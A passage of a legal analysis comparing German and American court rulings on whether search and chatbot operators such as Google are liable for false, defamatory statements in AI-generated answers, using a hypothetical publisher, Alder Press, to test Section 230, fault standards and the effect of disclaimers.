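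The court didn't base the claim on the EU's AI Act either, because the Act only lets people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any other remedies they have. It did use the Act's term "provider" when it called Google the provider of the AI.

### The perfume case in Berlin

On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II rejected a perfume company's application against Google (52 O 62/26 eV). The company, part of a group that sells brand-name perfumes through selected dealers, objected to answers about "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones. When users asked for twins of a particular brand, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed sellers and linked to their websites. Advertisements for the original perfumes and the imitations sometimes appeared above the overview.

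The company claimed that Google had used its trademarks to advertise imitations, not that the answers were false. Under EU trademark law, such a claim can succeed only if Google itself "used" the trademarks, and the EU's Court of Justice has set two conditions for this. The user must act and have enough control over the use to be able to stop it. It must also use the trademark in its own commercial communication, meaning communication that promotes its own business, goods or services.

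The Berlin judges found that Google neither presented the content as its own nor adopted it, so it didn't have to distance itself from the text. They reasoned that an attentive user knows that a search engine doesn't sell perfume, and understands that the AI summarises relevant search results because the text is full of links and previews. In their view, the conclusion would be the same even if the AI didn't expressly refer to its sources.

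They found that Google didn't control the content of the answers, which depended on which third-party information matched the query. The company had given no indication that Google favoured the websites of Google's advertising customers. The advertisements above the overview made no difference. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2010 that Google doesn't itself use a trademark merely by letting advertisers book it as a search term for a fee.

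The company's claim under competition law also failed. The company sells perfume and Google runs a search engine, so they don't compete. Google had no contracts with the sellers of imitations to name them in the answers, and it received no share of their sales.

The company had also made clear that it was not accusing Google of failing to act after a complaint (paragraph 33). It wanted the trademarks banned from the answers, whatever their sources. The court therefore never examined what Google would have had to do after being notified.

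### Whether the rulings conflict

The Munich and Berlin results are compatible, because the Berlin court could have called the AI answers Google's own statements and still rejected the trademark claim. Similarly, a magazine article that compares expensive perfumes with cheap imitations is the magazine's own content, but the magazine isn't using the trademarks to sell perfume.

| | Munich | Berlin |
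|---|---|---|
| Claim | Damage to a company's reputation | Use of trademarks and unfair competition |
| Complaint about the text | It was false and partly in no linked page | It promoted imitations |
| What the claimant had to show | Google caused an unlawful statement | Google used the trademark in its own commercial communication |
| Failure to act after a complaint | Part of the case | Expressly not part of it |
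| Whose content | Google's own | Not Google's own |

SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, also thinks the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. It argues that both courts asked whether the text looked like a search result or an independent statement, and that they reached different conclusions because the texts were different. The perfume answers largely kept to what the search results contained, while the Munich overview evaluated a company, gave advice and added claims.

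That explains a good deal, but the courts' reasons still differ. The Berlin judges thought that users recognise an AI answer as a summary of other people's pages, while the Munich judges thought that it reads as a complete statement that users have little reason to check. Both are general views about the same product, and neither depends on whether the case involved perfume or publishers.

The two courts also described Google's control differently. The Munich court said that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court said that Google had no decisive influence on the content and that the answer depended "exclusively" on what third parties had published. This is partly because the trademark test is about control over the use of a particular sign. But as an account of the technology, the Berlin description leaves out Google's ranking and the model's memory. The court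 had no reason to consider additions from memory, because nobody claimed that the perfume answers contained any.

If the publishers had sued in Berlin, the judges would have had to apply section 1004, which doesn't require commercial communication. If they had kept to their view of users, they might have treated Google as an indirect interferer. Google would then have had to act only after notice of an obvious violation, and it denied that the violation was obvious. Or the judges might have decided that an invented connection can't be a third party's content. Their ruling doesn't settle which view they would have taken, so Alder Press couldn't predict from it how a Berlin court would treat the invented fine. Neither regional court's decision binds the other court.

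### Objections to the Munich ruling

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach. The law firm points out that search engines have long selected, ranked and presented information automatically, and it doubts that putting the result into sentences should by itself make it the operator's statement. It also warns that operators who are liable for every answer may suppress too much.

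The first objection has force against the premise about the overview's own words and structure. Search engines were already showing extracts in an order they chose, and it isn't obvious why a well-made summary should change everything. The objection has little force against the premise about statements that appear in no linked page, because ranking a damaging page first can't create a connection between a publisher and a firm that the page doesn't make.

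Too much suppression is a real danger, most of all for claims that may have come from reviews. A company with many dissatisfied customers could complain about every critical overview, and Google would then have to substantiate the criticism or drop it. Users could still find the reviews through ordinary links, though less conveniently.

Grünecker also cites the EU's new Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which doesn't treat everything a general AI model writes as authored by its provider. This is weak support, because the code isn't binding and a code about transparency need not settle who is liable for a false accusation.

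The firm points out that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to operators than whose statement the text is. Complaints arrive all the time, and an operator needs people and procedures to deal with them however a court decides that question.

### Other German cases and the appeals

Courts had held operators responsible for automated statements before. In February 2024, the Regional Court of Kiel ruled against a company information portal whose software had wrongly listed a firm as facing deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets (6 O 151/23). The court treated the operator as a direct interferer because it had chosen to publish such reports automatically. The case did not involve a language model, but the reasoning is close to the Munich premise about control.

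On 10 September 2025, the Regional Court of Frankfurt dismissed a competition law claim over an AI Overview about surgery (2-06 O 271/25). The court accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor, but found that this one was not false, PPC Land reports. *Lawsuit against Google AI*, from heise online, connects the claim to the worry that people who get an AI answer no longer click on websites. On 23 September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up (324 O 461/25).

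In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging with the Munich ruling. He adds a decision of 12 May 2026 by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which found a similar duty in unfair-competition law (4 UKl 3/25). The direction is clear enough, but "convergence" is a strong word, because the claimant in Frankfurt lost, the courts applied different laws, and Vetrugno doesn't discuss the Berlin ruling.

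A later case supports the Munich ruling more directly. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a preliminary injunction that the Regional Court of Aachen issued on 24 September 2026 over an answer in AI Mode (8 O 268/26). A doctor had left his post as a professor at a university hospital in June. If someone searched for his name together with the German word for suspension from work, the answer stated that he had been suspended and convicted of a crime and had fought several cases in the labour courts. All of this concerned another former professor.

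The doctor wrote to Google on 28 August, the day a colleague told him about the answer, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter of 15 September didn't help either. The court then prohibited three versions of the text. It followed the Munich reasoning that the AI makes new statements of its own, but it also relied on the two complaints. Like the Munich ruling, this ruling therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone went to court without first complaining to the operator.

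Xpert.Digital quotes a statement on the Munich ruling, apparently from Google: "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal." In July 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* entry still listed the injunction as in force. No appeal decision in either the Munich or the Berlin case seems to have become public by early December.

Appeals in these two cases can go only as far as a higher regional court, because German procedure doesn't allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice over preliminary injunctions. The Federal Court could decide whose statement an AI Overview is if one of the parties brought a full lawsuit. It may get to address AI answers sooner in the Hamm case, where the court allowed an appeal. But that case is about unfair competition, so the judges could decide it without saying who is responsible for damage to a reputation.

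## Who created the statement and what the company knew, in American law

If Alder Press sued for defamation in the United States, it would face two obstacles that the publishers in Munich did not. The operator could argue that Section 230, a federal law of 1996, bars the claim because the statement came from someone else. If that argument failed, Alder Press would still have to show that the operator was at fault. The Munich publishers only wanted the statements to stop, and German law doesn't require fault for that. American defamation plaintiffs usually seek damages, which depend on what the defendant knew or should have known.

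### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, quotes the definition of such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same statement, and an operator that created part of it can't treat it as entirely someone else's.

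In ordinary defamation law, a person who repeats a false accusation is liable for it even if they name whoever made it first. A newspaper that printed the complaints about Alder Press could therefore be sued over them, but Section 230 protects a review site that hosts them. A federal appeals court decided in *Zeran v. America Online* in 1997 that a site keeps this protection even after someone complains. Hosts have less protection under the EU's Digital Services Act.

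"Development" is vague, since any site that sorts or displays text develops it in some sense. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed the meaning in 2008 in a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding shared housing. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match people. Fair housing groups said this was illegal discrimination. The court held that a site helps to develop illegal content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Under that test, Roommates.com had helped to develop the content it required from users, but not what they wrote in an open comment box.

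The judges illustrated the test with an editor who changes a user's message. The editor keeps the protection when correcting the spelling or trimming the length, but loses it when deleting "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork", because that deletion makes the message libellous.

### Applying the test to the Alder Press answer

The test applies to each statement separately, so one answer can contain both protected and unprotected claims.

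| Claim | What other people provided | What the system added | Case for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Late deliveries | Two customers' complaints on Page A | Shorter wording, without the number | Good |
| 3. Bills businesses after phone calls | Page B's description of Alder Register | The connection to Alder Press | Weak |
| 1. Known for dubious practices | Complaints about lateness, and a warning about another firm | The judgement and the supposed reputation | Weak |
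| 4. Fined in 2023 | Nothing on either page | The whole accusation | Very weak |

If the two customers were lying and their magazines had arrived on time, Claim 2 would be false, but the customers would have created the falsehood and the summary would only have paraphrased it. A direct quotation would be even safer for the operator. If the model had written that Alder Press takes money and never delivers, the operator would have added a more serious accusation and weakened its case.

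Claim 3 takes nearly all its words from Page B, but that doesn't help the operator much, because Page B is accurate and doesn't harm Alder Press. The sentence became defamatory only when the system gave it a new subject, much as the message about the artwork became libellous when the editor deleted a word.

For claim 4, a court would hardly need the material-contribution test, because neither page provided the accusation. The operator might reply that the model had learned of the fine from a newspaper report in its training data. If such a report exists, another party did at least provide the information. But the operator would have to connect the sentence with that report, and the model has no record of where it learned a fact. If no report exists, the operator can argue only that the model learned its vocabulary from other people, which is also true of every human author.

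### The arguments for and against protection

Law professor Derek Bambauer and computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu argued in their 2023 essay *Authorbots* that in many cases Section 230 is likely to protect services that include ChatGPT. The lawyer Jess Miers took the same side that year, comparing chatbots with search extracts and autocomplete, whose output also depends on other people's text and on what the user types.

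One precedent helps their side. A Texan named Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name on Google and found an extract in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared shortly before his name. He had never faced such a charge. The words belonged to a different case, listed next to his in a list of court decisions. As in claim 3, an automated system had joined a true accusation to the wrong name. In 2016, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google even though it had left the extract up after he complained.

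Claim 3 differs from Google's extract, which copied fragments from one page and separated them with dots, so a reader could see that something was missing. Claim 3 is a complete sentence with Alder Press as its subject, and no page contains that sentence or anything that means the same.

Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take the other side in *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded Hoover Institution discussion that covers why Section 230 "offers no protection for AI-generated content". At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content when it writes poetry or polemics, and that Section 230 doesn't protect what it writes.

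Search answers are difficult for both sides because they summarize their sources but also add new information. A summary of Page A condenses what customers wrote, but the search answer added the fine. The strongest argument against protection is the wording of Section 230, which requires that someone else provided the information. That argument is strongest for claims that go beyond the sources and weakest for close paraphrases. A rule that Section 230 never covers AI text would treat claim 2 too harshly, while a rule that it always does would leave nobody liable for claim 4.

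Grünecker worries that the Munich ruling will lead liable operators to suppress too much. That concern applies here too, but it is a much stronger reason to protect faithful summaries than to protect invented accusations.

### Bouck and Suddeth

Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California considered AI-written text in *Bouck v. Meta* on 24 March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters promote a cheap share to raise its price and then sell their own holdings. The fraudsters found victims through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. One advertisement showed Savita Subramanian, a strategist at Bank of America, apparently promoting a free trading group with daily returns of 30% to 40%.

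The investors argued that Meta, which owns both platforms, had helped make the advertisements. Tushnet describes three tools from their complaint. One chose the format and layout, and another mixed an advertiser's images and text into new combinations. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to create new text and images. A Reuters journalist had tested it by asking for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated that phrase and added lines the journalist hadn't supplied, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

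Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without the scammers' input, but he regarded the language as Meta's creation. If the allegations were true, Meta had generated some of the false statements itself, and Section 230 didn't protect it. He did not find that Meta had done so, because at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs objected to how Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim, because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta's tools for distributing it were neutral.

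The two rulings would protect a search operator for ranking Page B highly and linking to it, but not for a false sentence that its model wrote beside the link. Pointing out that the user had asked whether Alder Press was a scam wouldn't help the operator either, since a prompt from someone else didn't help Meta.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes one possible reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 covers text that a model repeats verbatim but not text that it newly creates. Even a faithful paraphrase would then be unprotected. *Bouck* doesn't require this result. The Ninth Circuit's test is about contributing to the illegality, and the lines in the Reuters test were not only new but also made the fraud more persuasive, which changing "came late" to "arrived late" doesn't do.

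On 11 June 2026, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under a 1998 law that bars many group lawsuits under state law over false statements in share dealings. The law applied because the investors had argued that Meta helped to write the advertisements, which made their case a claim about Meta's own false statements. Goldman reports that in July the same court dismissed two similar lawsuits for the same reason. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who advise on advertising, think that platforms may lose Section 230's protection for AI-written advertisements if other courts follow *Bouck*, though a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

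### Negligence and actual malice

Without Section 230, Alder Press would still have to prove its case. In Delaware, for example, a plaintiff must show that the statement was defamatory, that it referred to the plaintiff, that it reached someone else who would understand its damaging meaning, and that it caused injury. The plaintiff must also prove fault, and the Supreme Court has set different standards of fault for different plaintiffs.

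A private person or company usually has to show that the publisher was negligent, meaning it didn't take reasonable care to find out whether the statement was true. A public official or public figure has to show "actual malice". Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, this has meant that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with spite. Recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, so careless work isn't enough. The plaintiff must also prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

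Alder Press would probably count as a private figure, unless it had taken a prominent part in some public controversy. It could then recover its proven losses by showing negligence. If a court considered the accusation a matter of public concern, Alder Press would need to prove actual malice to obtain punitive damages or damages presumed without proof of loss.

Judge Learned Hand put the general idea of negligence into a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

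*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Courts rarely do this calculation in defamation cases, but it shows which facts would matter for a search service. Take a checker that costs one cent per answer, which is roughly what RT4CHART costs, and assume that it catches 90% of invented accusations. If one in 100 answers about small firms contains such an accusation, catching each one costs $0.01 / (0.01 × 0.9), or about $1.11. If the rate is one in 10,000, it costs about $111.

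Either sum is small next to a lost contract, and losing good answers is the larger burden. At the first rate, the hypothetical checker from earlier, which wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, would flag 5.5 sound answers for every accusation it catches. At the second rate, it would flag about 555. A court could reasonably call the operator careless for omitting the checker at the first rate and hesitate to do so at the second. Alder Press would need the operator's internal data to show which rate is closer to the truth.

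### Whose knowledge counts

Actual malice is hard to apply to a search answer because it concerns a state of mind, and nobody at the operator reads the answer before the user does. Under the rule for organisations in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion, the plaintiff must bring the state of mind "home" to the people responsible for the publication. Adding up what different departments knew isn't enough.

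The rule comes from *Sullivan* itself. The New York Times had printed an advertisement with several errors, some of which articles in its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that having those articles didn't show that the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because the staff responsible for the advertisement hadn't checked them. Similarly, the operator's system had retrieved the full text of Page B, which names Alder Register, but no person at the company had compared that name with the answer. That failure might be negligent, but it doesn't show that the company knew the answer was false.

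General knowledge that a model makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the chatbot responded that the radio host Mark Walters was "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds" from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of this.

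A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, before trial. According to the law firm Benesch, the court held that the statement had no defamatory meaning, given OpenAI's warnings to users about errors, and that OpenAI lacked the necessary state of mind. Walters had argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. Adams recounts that the court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

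The Georgia court also rejected negligence. Walters hadn't shown what precautions a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have taken, or that OpenAI hadn't taken them. Holding OpenAI liable merely for releasing a fallible system would have imposed liability without fault. A plaintiff today could offer more evidence on this point, because researchers have since measured what checkers catch and what they cost.

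*Bouck* suggests another way to establish what a company knew. The investors accused Meta of aiding fraud, which requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong. Meta replied that software had reviewed the advertisements and that no employee had noticed anything. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to let software do the review. He thought a jury could infer knowledge because the advertisements were absurd on their face. He even considered it possible that Meta learned of the fraud when a scammer typed the request into the AI tool.

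Goldman criticises the judge for deciding, without examining the question, when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet objects that the ruling penalises Meta for having an automated review instead of none. The same problem could arise for a search service that runs a checker. If the checker flags a false accusation and the service shows it anyway, Alder Press has a record that looks like evidence of knowledge, which an operator without a checker wouldn't have. A sensible rule would count an ignored flag against the operator but also treat the failure to check as possible negligence, so that not checking wouldn't be the safer choice.

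A complaint avoids most of these difficulties because a person can read it. It is also more useful against a search service than against a newspaper. Actual malice depends on what the publisher knew at the time of publication, so a complaint about a printed article usually comes too late. A search service writes a new answer for each query, so a complaint about one answer comes before later answers are published. If Alder Press complained to the operator about the invented fine and the service repeated it a month later, the operator could no longer say that it had no reason to doubt that statement. It could still say so about the phone calls if Alder Press hadn't mentioned them.

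### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist and filmmaker, says he complained to Google repeatedly before he sued. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his lawsuit. Most of the facts in her opinion are allegations from his complaint, which she had to accept as true when deciding Google's motion.

Starbuck's complaint is about chatbots, mainly Google's Gemini and Gemma, rather than summaries of search results. He alleges that the chatbots invented both the accusations and the sources for them. The Munich case was different because real pages appeared beside the false text.

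The first warnings concerned Bard, a chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. On 13 December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Bard was spreading falsehoods about him, including a connection to a white supremacist, and he tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again on 22 February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation. Google's legal department later received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025.

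The lawsuit is about 22 statements that Google's products allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that Starbuck committed sexual assault, raped a minor, and stalked a former wife who doesn't exist. Four place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. The last was that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google didn't argue that any of the statements were true.

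Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, describes Bard's statements as the basis of the lawsuit. In the court's written opinion, those statements are only background that may help show what Google knew.

Google made three arguments for dismissal:

| Google's argument | Judge Adams's answer |
|---|---|
| Starbuck hadn't identified who received the statements. | Two people had asked him about such accusations, and he alleged that his children, his colleagues and many other users had received them. That was enough for now. |
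| Nothing showed that Google acted with actual malice. | The letters may have identified the false statements and reached the people responsible for the products. |
| He hadn't described the damage that Tennessee law requires. | He had described emotional distress, including fear of attacks on his family, which was enough in Tennessee. |

Part of Starbuck's case rests on what the chatbot wrote about itself. It allegedly wrote that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, and that it had been engineered to be biased against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a product he accused of constantly lying. Adams replied that she couldn't assume at this stage that the product never told the truth.

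These admissions are weak evidence. Nothing in the opinion establishes that the chatbot had access to usage records or to its developers' intentions. It could have invented a precise figure such as 2,843,917, just as it invented the shooting. Google's own logs should settle the matter if the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

The two letters are much better evidence, but Adams didn't know what they contained and noted only that they might have listed the same 22 statements. The first five statements came two days after the second letter, so Google could argue that it had little time to act, but the last came 66 days after it. However, Google would not have learned from a letter about assault accusations that its product would invent a shooting. The letter might still support a finding of recklessness if the people responsible knew that the product kept inventing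 crimes for this man and let it go on answering questions about him.

The result also depended partly on Delaware's rules, which let a complaint proceed if success is possible. Federal courts require success to be plausible, so the same allegations might have failed there.

Adams left the hardest issues open. Google had assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she took no position on that. She put off deciding what effect any warnings to users had, and she didn't decide whether Delaware or Tennessee law applied or whether a legal department counts as responsible for a chatbot's output. Her opinion doesn't mention Section 230. The motion was decided on other arguments, so the ruling shouldn't be read as a rejection of that defence.

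### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit in federal court in Illinois is more directly about search answers, because it concerns AI Overviews that named a source. Keene went from prison to working for the FBI, and the television series *Black Bird* tells his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in late May 2025 an overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". A later version added that the sentence was for murdering three women.

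Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Either side can check this, since Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles. The reference to Wikipedia gives Google a good argument that someone else provided the information only if the article contained the claim. If it didn't, the reference probably made the accusation more believable. The life sentence fits Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, so the overview may have mixed up the two men.

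Judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's defamation case against Google continue in September 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. Keene must prove actual malice because he is a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only on certain matters. Google had argued that its warnings about mistakes kept readers from taking overviews as fact, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared. He did not rule that Google had defamed Keene.

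Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. He says that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. He also lists new statements from 2026:

- On 15 June, an overview again had him serving a life sentence without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina.
- On 8 July, he was a "successful drug/gun dealer".
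- On 27 September, he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
- On 28 September, he had received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

If the allegations are correct, the first of these helps Keene most because it repeats, more than a year later, an accusation that he had already reported and Google had apologised for. The others are different accusations, so his earlier complaints don't show that Google knew they were false. Some may also be partly true. He denies selling guns and being a kingpin, but his criminal past is part of the story that made him known.

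The amount he wants is unclear. The first page of the amended complaint gives at least $2.5 million, but a later paragraph has "$250.000.000", which is a hundred times as much if the full stops are meant as commas. Bot Mutiny found no response from Google to the amended complaint by mid-October.

### Wolf River Electric and other pending cases

The American case most like Alder Press's is Wolf River Electric's against Google. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* summarises the complaint, which the Minnesota solar company brought in March 2025. An AI Overview allegedly stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Wolf River says this was false, Google's tool had made it up and the cited pages didn't support it. The company also says customers cancelled contracts, and it is seeking more than $100 million.

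If Wolf River proves these allegations, the accusation would match claim 4, where none of the cited pages reports the official action against the company. As a local solar company, Wolf River may also count as a private plaintiff, in which case it would need to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses. The case could therefore test whether a search company fails to take reasonable care if it doesn't check its answers. Neither *Starbuck* nor *Keene* is likely to test this.

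So far, the courts have dealt mainly with where to hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court, and the plaintiff asked for it to be sent back. In January 2026, the federal court returned it to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*. No decision on Google's liability seems to have become public by early December 2026.

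In another case against Google's parent company, *Murray v. Alphabet*, a man from Utah alleges that accusations of sex crimes against him appeared only in AI Overview. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* observes that most plaintiffs in AI libel cases similarly allege that the false statements appeared only in the AI's output. They don't accuse the company of repeating someone else's false page, perhaps because Section 230 would give the company its strongest defense against that claim.

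Two lawsuits over statements about a man named Grybniak depart from that pattern and are harder to judge. According to Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, he did violate securities rules, but ones that don't require intent to deceive. The complaints allege that Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, mischaracterised those violations. Grok's answer began with "Yes" and cited the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator, and a federal court ruling. Reason considers the reference to the regulator accurate but the reference to the court apparently wrong. Grybniak says that both companies continued after he told them of the errors.

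If an answer describes a careless violation as fraud, the sources supply the person, the agency and the case, and the model adds only the claim of intent. Under the Roommates.com test, the operator could lose its protection for that addition alone, because it is what makes the statement defamatory. Proving fault would be harder than for an invented fine, because an employee who received Grybniak's complaint would have to understand the difference between two kinds of securities violation to know that the answer was false.

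## Whether warnings and links shift responsibility to the reader

Even if the statement is their own, operators can still argue in their defence that nobody should have believed it.

1. Readers know that AI can make mistakes.
2. The answer carries a warning, links to sources, or both.
3. Readers can therefore check it.
4. So a reasonable reader doesn't take the answer as fact.

The fourth statement can be false even if the first three are true. Everyone knows that newspapers make mistakes, but a newspaper can't defend a false accusation by saying so. Knowing that a source makes mistakes is a reason to believe it less, but a sensible reader may still believe it quite a lot.

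Suppose a reader assumes that 2% of small publishers have been fined at some point. Suppose also that an AI search service reports the fine for 80% of those publishers and invents one for 1% of the others (all invented figures). After reading that Alder Press was fined, the reader should put the probability at

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 62%

If the service invented fines ten times as often, the result would be 14%, still seven times the original 2% and probably enough to make a customer switch publishers.

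### The argument in American courts

Google used this defence in *Keene*, the case about AI Overviews that described James Keene as serving a life sentence. In a brief of 12 January 2026, it told the judge that ordinary users wouldn't believe AI Overviews convey facts because of the accompanying disclaimers, according to Law360's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that Google had pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described overviews as starting points for research. The argument didn't end the case because the parties disputed whether the notice had appeared.

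One of the searches in Keene's complaint doesn't fit the description of a starting point very well. Someone asked about his net worth, and the overview allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". A person with that question has little reason to then check his criminal record.

The defence did succeed in *Walters v. OpenAI*, over ChatGPT's invented embezzlement accusation. In OpenAI's *Opening Brief ISO MSJ* (2024), the company argued that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as describing actual facts about Walters. Georgia law does require that a statement could be "reasonably understood as describing actual facts about the plaintiff", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. The court applied this test to a reasonable reader in the position of Fred Riehl, the journalist who had asked the question, and his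 position was unusual:

- ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't access the internet or open the link he had given it, and that it had no information about the period in which the lawsuit was filed. AEI, an American think tank, quotes this part of the order.
- He was on the board of the gun-rights foundation in the lawsuit, and Walters was one of its spokespeople.
- He knew that chatbots invent things, and he had seen OpenAI's disclaimers.
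- Within 90 minutes, he knew that the accusation was false.

The last three points come from Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, also attributes the result to the general warnings together with the warning signs in Riehl's session.

Very little of this carries over to an AI search answer. The service has searched the web, so it can't warn the user that it lacks web access, and the links suggest that it has read the relevant pages. A customer who looks up Alder Press is also unlikely to be on its board. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, similarly notes that the court set no general test for a "reasonable AI user" and relied on how familiar this user was with ChatGPT.

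Riehl also actually checked the accusation, rather than just being able to. If the only reader learns the truth within hours, the statement does little harm. OpenAI separately argued in its brief that Walters had suffered no injury. For a search answer, the operator would have to show that many unknown readers had also checked the claim.

American courts have been reluctant to decide the effect of warnings before hearing evidence. Haynes Boone recounts that the Georgia court refused, without giving reasons, to dismiss *Walters*, and ruled for OpenAI only after the parties had exchanged evidence. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams declined even to take judicial notice of Google's warnings, which would have meant accepting their contents without proof. She didn't know how prominent the warnings were at the time, how Google worded them, or whether they appeared to people asking about Starbuck. Google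 will probably have to prove all of this later.

Google had presented *Walters* to Adams as a two-part test: whether a reasonable reader would have been misled, and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams replied that Delaware law doesn't require the second part. She added that the two people who had asked Starbuck about the accusations evidently hadn't dismissed them right away. They checked by asking him directly, which few people would do with a company they were thinking of buying from.

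Google also argued in *Starbuck* that its warnings count against actual malice. The argument has some merit, since a publisher that warns of errors does not claim to be certain. But the warning is the same for every answer, so once Alder Press has told the operator that the fine never happened, a notice that AI may make mistakes gives readers much less information than the operator has. Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood.

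### The front-page reader in Munich

At the Munich hearing, Google argued that users can compare an overview with its sources by following the links. It said they also generally know they have to, because nobody should blindly trust information from an AI. LG München I accepted that both points might be true (paragraph 43). It still held Google liable, because the fact that further research could disprove a statement doesn't normally release whoever made it from liability.

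The judges compared users of AI Overviews to what German courts call front-page readers, people who see the headline at a newsstand and never open the magazine. If a headline makes a complete statement by itself, the publisher is liable for it even if the article inside corrects the impression. German courts apply the same rule to teasers, the short texts that advertise an article on a website or in an app. The judges found that an overview is also complete and understandable by itself. It contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it.

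Their last point was that an overview would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and had to read every linked page. Google could answer that a rough guide to the sources is still worth having, but the company doesn't usually describe the product that way. After the ruling, a Google spokesperson said that the company works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information", according to ASIS International. If that is true, a reasonable reader will believe most of what an overview says and has no way of telling which sentences are wrong.

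The finding that the overview gave no hint of unreliability is more open to dispute. The overview was labelled "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI), and a three-dot symbol opened a box with further explanations. The court mentioned both when it set out the facts but didn't discuss them in its answer to Google. Under the rule it applied, a statement means what an unprejudiced and sensible public understands it to mean, and context counts as far as readers can recognise it (paragraph 51). A notice behind three dots is hard to recognise. If a clear warning had appeared above the text, the court might have had to reason differently on this point. Such a warning would also have weakened its comparison with front-page readers, but not the principle that a reader's chance to check doesn't excuse the statement.

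The Frankfurt case about an overview on surgery shows that context can help an operator when it appears in the answer itself. The surgeons objected to one sentence, but the court read it together with the rest of the overview and found that it didn't misrepresent the procedure, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. Users could see the clarification without opening anything else.

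### An airline's chatbot and the page it linked to

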